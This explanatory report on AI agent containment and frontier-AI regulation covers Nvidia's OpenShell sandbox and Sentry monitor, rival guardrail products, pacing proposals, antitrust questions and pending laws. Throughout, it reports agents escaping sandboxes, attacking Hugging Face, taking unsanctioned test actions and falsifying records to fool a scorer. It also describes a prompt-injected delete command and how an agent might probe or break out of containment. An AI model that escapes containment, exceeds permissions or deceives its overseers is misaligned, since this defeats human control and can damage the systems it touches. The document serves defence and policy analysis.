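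Nvidia says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds. That figure covers only the time Sentry takes to act after detecting a violation, so it doesn't show how many violations Sentry would detect. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* noted that Nvidia had given few details. Still, automatic action would improve on what happened at OpenAI, where staff missed weeks of warnings. Nvidia's guidance calls for automatic quarantine, the strongest isolation and no communication by default when a lab tests frontier models or runs agents without their usual guardrails.

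### An agent that summarises complaints

Suppose a shop wants an agent to summarise the week's customer complaints. The agent may read the complaints database but not write to it. Programs reach the database through a web interface that uses different types of request for reading, adding and deleting records.

The operator drafts a policy that lists two destinations, the complaints interface and the AI model. The shop has also set a boundary that forbids any agent of this kind from altering customer records. In the first draft, the operator carelessly grants full access to the interface. The prover reports an action that the policy permits but the boundary forbids, such as deleting a complaint. After the operator narrows the permission to reading, the prover shows that no such action exists.

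The gateway then creates a sandbox with this policy. The supervisor confirms that the sandbox's restrictions are in place, and only then does the agent start. Its first request goes through:

1. The agent asks to read this week's complaints. The sandbox has no network connection of its own, so the request goes to the supervisor.
2. The supervisor checks the address and the program that sent the request, and sees that it is a read. Everything matches the policy.
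3. The supervisor replaces the placeholder with the real database key and forwards the request. The complaints come back.
4. The agent sends the complaints to the model, on the path that Sentry monitors, and the model returns a summary.
5. The agent saves the summary in its working folder, where the kernel allows it to write.

The agent then finds two identical complaints from one customer and sends a request to delete the duplicate. The supervisor recognises the address and the program, but the policy permits only reading, so it returns the web's standard "403 Forbidden" error with a description of the violation. It does not forward the request to the database or release the real key.

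The agent could sensibly mention the duplicate in its summary and stop. If it looked for another key elsewhere on the machine, the kernel would keep it out of any folder the policy doesn't list. It couldn't edit the policy either, because the gateway and supervisor are outside the sandbox. If it broke out of the sandbox through an unknown flaw, its traffic would still have to cross the BlueField-4, where Sentry is supposed to block it.

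An agent that is refused network access can also ask for it. Nvidia's *Use Policy Advisor* describes a feature, off by default, that lets the agent propose a narrow change to its network rules. A person outside the sandbox approves or rejects the exact rule, with the agent's reasons as background. Salesforce has linked OpenShell to its messaging service, Slack, so that staff can approve or reject changes there, according to The Indian Express' *Amid calls for ‘pacing,’ a new Nvidia safety tool* (2026).

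Two settings could undermine the protection in this example. Nvidia's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* explains that OpenShell blocks unlisted destinations by default, but only logs violations of the finer rules on what a request may do. The supervisor would log the agent's request to delete the complaint, then forward it. Nvidia recommends starting this way to find out whether the rules would interrupt legitimate work, and then switching to "enforce". Until a shop makes that switch, its agent could still delete complaints.

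The other setting is the type of connection. Many programs connect to databases directly, using the database's own protocol, and OpenShell applies no read or write rules to that traffic, so the shop would have to give the agent a read-only database account. OpenShell does refuse to attach its managed credentials to these uninspected connections unless an operator makes an explicit exception.

### Licences, hardware and testing

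| Part | Availability | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenShell, including the policy prover | Open source, under the Apache 2.0 licence | A recent version of Linux, on Arm or x86 processors |
| Sentry | Optional part of a reference design | Nvidia servers with BlueField-4 |
| Vera, Nvidia's own main processor | Commercial product | Not required for OpenShell |

The Apache licence lets anyone use, change and sell the OpenShell code. HotHardware reports that OpenShell runs on Arm chips and x86 chips, the type that Intel and AMD make. At the launch, Nvidia made the slightly weaker claim that OpenShell "can be extended" to platforms from Arm and Intel, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026).

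The main argument for buying Vera is its speed. Nvidia (2026) cites measurements by CoreWeave, a cloud company, in which sandboxes started more than three times as fast on Vera as on a leading x86 processor. A single rack could hold over 11,000 agent environments. This speed and capacity may matter to a lab that runs tens of thousands of agents, but they don't make each sandbox safer.

A business with ordinary servers can't simply download Sentry. It is a reference design, a published blueprint from which other companies build their own products, so the quality of each installation will also depend on who builds it. Without Sentry, OpenShell still enforces rules from outside the agent's process, but it has no independent hardware behind it if an agent takes over the machine.

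As of early December 2026, no outside organisation appears to have published a test of OpenShell or Sentry. In March, Ashley said OpenShell still needed third-party security audits and working installations in regulated industries before large companies could adopt it with confidence.

Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* summarises an experiment that Nvidia ran and published. Agents tried to get write access to a protected code repository by proposing changes to their own policy, and an AI reviewer decided whether to approve them. In 416 decisions, the reviewer made one mistake, approving a malformed proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository.

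The result is encouraging about having a second check behind an AI reviewer, but it is weak evidence about containment. The twelve sessions lasted nine hours in total, whereas the Hugging Face attack lasted days and involved hundreds of agents. The experiment also focused on the approval process. A harder test would give skilled outside attackers, both human and AI, enough time to look for flaws in the sandbox, the supervisor and the DPU. Anyone can test the sandbox and supervisor because OpenShell's code is public, but testing Sentry requires the hardware.

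### Rival products

Before Nvidia launched the platform in September, a small company called nolabs released Nono, a free sandbox that also uses out-of-process enforcement and relies on the kernel. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) describes a very similar way of handling credentials, in which a tool gets a stand-in and a trusted program outside the sandbox inserts the real credential. Nono needs no special hardware and runs on Linux and macOS, and on Windows through a Linux layer. It also gives each tool its own permissions, which expire when the tool finishes.

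Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has the closest equivalent to the policy prover. Its Greenlight service, available in preview since the start of December, blocks access to tools and network destinations by default and checks each action against approved rules. A language model drafts the rules from a company's own documents and past activity. Automated reasoning then checks these rules for conflicts and for routes to resources that should be off limits. Before accepting a rule, staff can see which recorded actions it would have blocked, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026).

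Greenlight focuses more on business rules than OpenShell does. Delta Air Lines plans to use it to verify that its agents follow the airline's policies, which are hard to express as lists of files and addresses. Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* calculates that an agent handling 100,000 rebookings a day with a 1% error rate could strand 1,000 passengers. AWS says its proofs hold only for the rules and the system that the customer has modelled, and the same condition applies to Nvidia's.

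Google's semantic governance policies, also in preview, instead use a second language model as a judge outside the agent. A company writes rules in ordinary language, and the judge checks each proposed action against those rules and the user's request. In Google's example, an agent reads a planning document that contains a hidden command to delete some drafts. The agent has permission to delete drafts, so a list of permissions alone would not stop it, but the judge blocks the deletion because the user never requested it.

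A judge like this might have stopped the Melbourne agent from changing the gym's booking system. OpenShell could have done so only if somebody had written a rule against the change. But Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (2026) reports that Google warns the judge's verdicts may vary, recommends trial runs before enforcement and tells customers to keep their other controls. The judge also does not evaluate responses that the model streams piece by piece. A careful company could use both products, because Google's is better at recognising an action that is permitted but unwanted, while OpenShell is better at refusing a forbidden action every time.

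## The case for slowing frontier development

OpenShell and its rivals will have to contain whatever models the labs build next. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks the labs should also build those models more slowly. In his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that two developments had convinced him.

Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He also pointed to the attack on Hugging Face, and argues that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers controlled by an attacker. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

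Amodei presents the forecast as a worry and gives no calculation to support it. The July attack fell far short of what he describes, since most of the agents' actions against a single company failed. To control much of the internet, agents would have to break into a vast number of differently configured machines and keep the owners from cleaning them.

The evidence on speed is better. In November METR, the nonprofit that investigated the July attack, found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI doing AI research, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an account hostile to Amodei. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. If the estimate is right, it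 makes short forecasts in general more plausible, but it doesn't show that a botnet will come next.

### The argument step by step

The case for a slowdown doesn't depend on the botnet or its date. It runs like this:

1. Models are gaining capability faster than researchers are learning to make them safe.
2. Containment alone cannot close that gap.
3. Work on alignment could close it, given enough time.
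4. So the labs should slow the growth in capability and spend the time on alignment.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, supports the first step. In a 6 September essay, he wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (quoted in The Indian Express, *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay*). OpenAI has also found that more capable models are harder to monitor.

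But alignment is improving too. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra, unveiled in early September, its most aligned model yet, and Anthropic's newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when the company re-created the incident. Nobody measures capability and alignment on a common scale, so the claim that capability is improving faster is a judgement by people who see the models up close. They may well be right, but outsiders can't confirm it from published numbers.

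The second step rests on incidents such as OpenAI's, where agents escaped through unknown flaws. Agents also push against their limits fairly often. In late July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, logged 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%). At that rate, a lab that runs tens of thousands of agents should expect some of them to try any gap in their containment. The lab can isolate agents during tests, but not while they are doing real work.

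The third step matters most because a slowdown fixes nothing by itself, as Amodei accepts. He thought the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, and he compares studying them for alignment risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He would use the time to improve day-to-day operations, alignment, testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

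Anthropic's change of mind about its own incidents is a good example of what researchers can learn with more time. They needed until September to trace the incidents to faults in the models, and they learned this from models they already had.

A sceptic could use the bacteria comparison against Amodei. If the models of 2023 were too weak to reveal the problems of 2026, the models of 2026 may be too weak to reveal those of 2028, and a lab that slows down would spend the time on the wrong failures. Amodei's best reply is that today's models already deceive, cheat and break into computers, and that nobody can reliably stop them. There is little reason to wait for worse examples before working on these problems. Still, his claim that "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk is another estimate without a derivation. Alignment research is likely to speed up with more people and time,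 as the claim assumes, but it also assumes that a year or two is about the right amount, and nobody knows whether it is.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how far AI systems may surpass people. They think even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand, so some limits on capability would have to remain after the alignment problem is solved.

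### Amodei's three steps and five principles

The September essay proposes three steps, which need not be strictly sequential. The first is for each frontier lab to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees, who could check whether the lab keeps its promises. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and such evaluators are now at work. The second is for labs in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third is for democratic governments to try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Because laws take time, Amodei wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily while legislators work.

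Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into an outline for legislation on 30 November. It has five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** Labs would assess the risks before each frontier training run, and independent auditors would check the reports.
- **Testing and auditing.** A government body or licensed outside testers would examine models and could block a release.
- **Embedded evaluators.** The law would require what Anthropic has accepted voluntarily, on the model of the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.
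- **Speed limits on self-improvement.** A new model would have to wait before it could help to build more capable ones.
- **Pacing the frontier.** Companies would have to take enough time to make their models safe as capability grows.

Amodei wants these rules to be a minimum that American states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply. Several bills in Congress overlap with his outline.

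The first three principles would mostly make existing practices mandatory. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, supports them but doubts that they would constrain a reluctant company. He points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the leading labs already test their models, and that a lab could write a risk report that meets the legal requirements but reveals little. The speed limit is the newest proposal and the easiest to state as a number.

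### How a speed limit would work

AI companies have used AI for years to write code that filters data or makes chips run more efficiently. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor without human help or understanding, and that successor might do the same. Amodei calls this full recursive self-improvement. He says AI cannot do it yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should allow it. Lawmakers therefore have to draw a line somewhere between routine help and full automation.

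Amodei proposes a waiting period. After a lab finishes training a model significantly more capable than its predecessor, it could not use the new model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days. The predecessor would continue that work while people studied the new model. A qualified government agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

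Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, with an exemption for safety work. It may extend the period later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The exemption is sensible, since a better model may also be better at finding its own flaws. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety and which as capability. Much work could count as either. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

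*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), published some weeks before Amodei's second essay, describes how an outside auditor could at least check the dates. The lab would send the auditor a hash, a short digital fingerprint that matches only one exact version of a model. For a set number of days after that, the lab could use that version only for safety testing. Training could continue in the meantime, because a rule that blocked training would encourage labs to submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for example to counter a model that was already causing harm.

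*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the rule's effect using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delays artificial superintelligence (ASI), or AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The effect is small because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

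These figures depend on one forecasting model, and events could easily turn out differently. But the reason behind them is sound, and it shows a gap between Amodei's two essays. He wants to gain a year or two, but his most concrete rule would gain about four months. The agency's power to extend the wait, or the fifth principle, would have to supply the rest. The AI Futures Project has suggested a stronger version, in which labs could do AI research only with models trained at least nine months earlier. That would keep the research tools well behind the frontier instead of one step behind.

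### Pacing compared with a pause

In 2023 Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and many others signed an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei and Altman did not sign. Amodei still rejects a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the world would lose great benefits, and that he believes companies can build AI safely. Under pacing, training continues, but each model takes longer because the lab has to make it safe and outsiders have to confirm that it is.

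Slowing down and pausing differ less in practice than they seem to. Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will wait longer if its safety work is not ready. A lab that stops until it meets a condition is pausing, even if it calls the policy something else. Amodei rejects a different kind of pause, an industry-wide halt that has a fixed length or no end.

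Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. If Amodei said yes, his objection to a pause would be mainly about China and other rivals, and better verification could remove it. If he said no, his objection would rest on the benefits of AI and his confidence that companies can build it safely.

### What the other leaders endorsed

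Before the essay appeared, Altman had told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other labs, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). On 12 September he agreed publicly that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit embedded evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed the right way but "the details need working through", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

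Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. That is nearly the opposite of Amodei's speed limit, which applies to what a lab does with a new model internally, where the July attack began. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Musk nor Altman endorsed the full plan.

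Pachocki's position has changed. In his September essay, he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs had a shared set of "safety bars", which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce, but he did not call for the whole industry to slow. In *An Alien Mind*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads him as saying that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own where necessary but cannot solve the problem alone.

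On 22 November Pachocki went further and proposed that the labs agree not to cross shared capability thresholds until they can monitor their models better. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, explains that he would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has never seen. The usual formula for its logarithm is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

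Here N is the number of pieces of text, and p is the probability the model assigned to the piece that actually came next. A lower L means better prediction. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Recent models score below 0.8, the level at which Pachocki says transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity began to emerge. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the fall from 0.99 to 0.8 means that the typical probability assigned to the correct piece rose from about 37% to 45%. So a small change in the score can accompany a very large change in what a model can do.

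This would give the labs a number to agree on, which Amodei's fifth principle lacks. But Pachocki concedes that labs would find it hard to compare their scores, and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its scores with internal code that outsiders cannot check. The July attack suggests another weakness, because the persistence and teamwork that OpenAI had trained into one of its models might not affect how well it predicts text. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other evaluations, and would have to rely heavily on them.

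### China

Amodei has said that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If American labs alone slowed down by the year or two he hopes for, they would use up that lead and perhaps fall behind. President Trump rejected a slowdown on these grounds in September, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

Amodei proposes slowing China by other means, through tighter limits on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is more secure than Amodei suggests, because a Chinese lab that catches up would not necessarily push the frontier much further. A slower American frontier would also slow Chinese labs to the extent that they learn from American models.

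Export controls make the third step harder. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes China Daily, a state newspaper, as saying that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". The Global Times, another state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A government that believes this has little reason to slow down voluntarily. The United States and China have since set up a useful hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but it does not limit training in either country.

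The case for a long American slowdown depends heavily on chip controls working or on China agreeing to slow down too. A delay of a few months is easier to defend because it is shorter than the lead Amodei describes.

### The antitrust waiver and the lawsuit

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell, even if each could lawfully do so alone. Amodei recognized this difficulty in his September essay and asked the US government to mediate talks between labs, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Such a waiver would let labs compare safety methods and discuss standards without requiring the government to take part. It probably would not cover an agreement to train more slowly, which would reduce competition much more directly.

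Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed, largely on 12 September, to slow down, and so reduced the value of the subscriptions. The plaintiffs cite as evidence the public messages of support from Altman, Musk and Hassabis that day, and a July statement by senior lab employees about competitive pressure.

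The evidence of an agreement looks weak. The leaders praised an essay, and Musk then said research would probably not slow. Ten days later, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within minutes of each other. The July statement asked for government support, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for rules.

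Their general point is stronger. They accept that any company is free to slow down on its own for safety, but say that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". A private agreement among the leading labs could protect the public, but it could also protect the labs from competition with one another and with newcomers, and customers would have no way to tell which it was doing.

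Labs could coordinate without a waiver. Congress could impose the same waiting period on every lab, so they would need no agreement among themselves. Each lab could also publish its own standards and let outsiders check them, in the hope that rivals follow. Altman prefers to start with the second approach. He said that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Pachocki's shared thresholds would be harder to adopt without a waiver. Unless a government set the threshold, labs that promised one another not to cross a certain score would be making the kind of agreement that the plaintiffs say is illegal.

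### What the labs have actually stopped

Reports that OpenAI halted the training of new models are partly right. It paused training on GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks before a limited release, while its largest planned training run stayed on hold. On 26 September, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped a secure sandbox again the previous weekend and that the company was pausing training for a second time. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, which is narrower than a halt to all new models. It does not appear to have announced when the second pause ended.

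The September escape came two months after the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI already had strong reason to be careful. The escape is some of the best evidence for the claim that containment alone will not be enough.

Anthropic says no incident prompted its own delay to pretraining. It has also held back full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones until it gets better at detecting misuse. According to Amodei, the pretraining delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count suggests that the company had left a lot undone while moving at full speed, but it doesn't show how serious the issues were, and most such repairs would strengthen containment more than alignment.

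Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are more worried than these measures suggest. On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. According to Axios, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and the stronger models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others say training should stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

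OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. Axios relied on people inside the companies, and "many" could mean a small share of the thousands who work there. Anthropic's answer is still an important concession, because if a lab keeps a dangerous model internal and uses it to build the next one, the public is protected from misuse of that model but not from its escape. Amodei's waiting period would at least delay using the model to build its successor.

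### Those who want a full stop

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues that AI labs should stop rather than slow down, because they don't know how close the danger is. He compares them to a driver in thick fog who knows there is a canyon nearby. Driving more slowly would only postpone the fall. Häggström finds Anthropic's 14-day wait almost laughable. He calculates that if Anthropic is six generations of Claude away from an AI it can no longer stop, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the waits would add 84 days in total.

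The comparison to driving in fog fits if the labs learn nothing as they go. Amodei thinks they learn a great deal from each model, so going slower would let them see further ahead. Häggström would reply that some mistakes leave nobody alive to learn from them. Others in the field share his fear, including an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, saying there was a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade.

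Häggström also wants Anthropic to stop without waiting for its rivals. Supporters call this policy SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", and the writer Scott Alexander started a debate in November by arguing against it. Häggström argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever others do. Amodei believes that a leading lab can pull its competitors towards better practices but loses some of this influence if it falls behind.

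According to Amodei, the leading American labs are only a few months apart, so a stop by one of them would directly gain very little time. Nearly all the benefit would have to come from prompting governments to act. Governments would find it hard to ignore a leading AI company that gave up its business because it thought its product might kill everyone, but nobody can say whether they would act before a rival took the company's place.

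Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz says the essay doesn't explain why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely now, or how the company would find out if it was wrong.

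## The case for binding regulation

Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if necessary leaves the decision to Anthropic. Supporters of binding regulation want a public body to decide, with legal power over every frontier lab. Representative Greg Casar of Texas answered Amodei's November essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The essay itself outlined a law, so his criticism was a little unfair. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control, while the main bills in Congress would let frontier development continue under supervision.

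Mother Jones made a similar complaint about Nvidia's platform, arguing that, given Huang's remarks, the company is in effect presenting it as an alternative to government action. The platform protects only companies that install it and set it up well, and no law requires labs to do either.

### What a law can do that a promise can't

A law would cover labs that would rather not accept outside oversight. Anthropic chose to let in embedded evaluators. Senator Adam Schiff of California thinks such monitors are one of the most promising ideas so far, but argues that Congress must require them at every company. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) recalled what happened when Congress left technology companies to regulate themselves: "We failed on social media (and still are)."

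A law can also force companies to disclose what they would rather withhold. In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders that AI companies "have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". The letter, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), asked for government-set safety standards and mandatory independent audits. OpenAI said nothing about the German wiki for weeks, which supports the complaint. Anthropic has been more open, but it also decided for itself what outsiders could read.

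Finally, a law can let somebody outside the company stop a release. An embedded evaluator can report that a model is dangerous but can't block its release, and the White House accord is voluntary. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception" when introducing one of the three main federal proposals in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

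Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, makes the fullest case against relying on promises. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that banks have those supervisors only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. He argued that they would not be independent if the industry's own funders paid them like engineers, and that if they earned a fifth as much as the people working beside them, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic.

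Karpf expects independent monitoring without government enforcement to resemble Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after the accounting firm had approved its books. "In the absence of government enforcement, independent monitoring gets captured by industry," he writes. But US law already required Enron to have an outside audit. Andersen still failed as an auditor, while Enron was paying it large fees for both auditing and consulting. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board that inspects auditors. The example therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Karpf's, that compulsory audits are not enough if the company picks and pays the auditor.

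AI companies' safety claims still rest mostly on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points this out and proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators.

### Duties already in force

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts heavier duties on those with revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how they protect unreleased models from theft and how they deal with a model that evades oversight during internal use. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

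The California and New York laws define a reportable incident narrowly. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that they generally require actual harm, such as death or injury, but also cover a model that uses deception to evade its developer's controls. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and fell far short of California's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had no duty to report the attack. California could answer that some agents tried to falsify records of their actions, although they were trying to deceive a scorer rather than the company.

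The European Union's AI Act places broader duties on developers of the most capable general models, which it presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers must test their models, reduce serious risks, keep the models and their infrastructure secure, and report serious incidents without undue delay. But the Act mainly governs models that a company puts on the European market and exempts research and testing before that point, so it probably did not cover the internal model that did most of the damage in July.

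More state requirements are coming. Tam's *United States* reports that New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus that labs should adopt and publish safety frameworks. The weakness of this approach is that each company writes its own framework, and none of these laws specifies how a lab must contain an agent.

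### The three federal proposals

Three proposals in Congress would go further, though none is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
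|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Reps. Jacobs and Beyer, Democrats, and Maloy, Republican |
| Stage in early December | Summary of the revision published | Introduced | Discussion draft |
| Who is covered | Developers training models above 10²⁶ operations (July version) | Developers of advanced models | Developers of frontier models |
| What is required | Risk plans, incident reports and outside verification, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, incident reports, and tests before internal or public use |
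| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who can block a model | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, by refusing approval | Commerce Secretary |

FRONTIER has changed the most. Trahan introduced it in July with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. That version would have barred states from placing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trahan's revision of 19 November would let stronger state laws stand. It also adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

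Without federal safety standards, a verifier working under FRONTIER could check whether a company followed its own plan but would have no official standard for judging whether the plan was good enough. The bill does let the government suspend a model's development as well as its deployment as a last resort, according to FAI, a think tank that supports the bill.

MONITOR is a licensing system, so a company could no longer go ahead without approval. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice. But according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the president's executive order of 2 June only asks developers to offer the government voluntary access for up to 30 days, and expressly does not authorise licensing.

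The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three and the only one that would let the regulator set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", which would give legal force to something like Amodei's pacing. The regulator could also require "meaningful human oversight", and so could ban fully automated AI research. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, describes the bill in milder terms, saying companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

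Hashim and colleagues give a timetable only for the SAFE AI Act. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the bill's duties would begin 18 months after it became law, which would be September 2028 if it became law in March 2027. By some estimates, AI could be training its own successors by the summer of 2027, about a year or more before those duties would begin.

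Any of these bills may take a long time to become law. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in January will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that passing legislation will be difficult, partly because President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. He could veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

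### What they would have changed in 2026

MONITOR's requirement for approval before release would not have applied to the internal model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release it. The SAFE draft comes closer to covering it, because evaluators would also test models before a lab uses them internally. But the agents escaped during a test, and testing normally comes before deployment. Unless the regulator also set standards for test environments, it could have required a hacking test like OpenAI's without making that test any safer.

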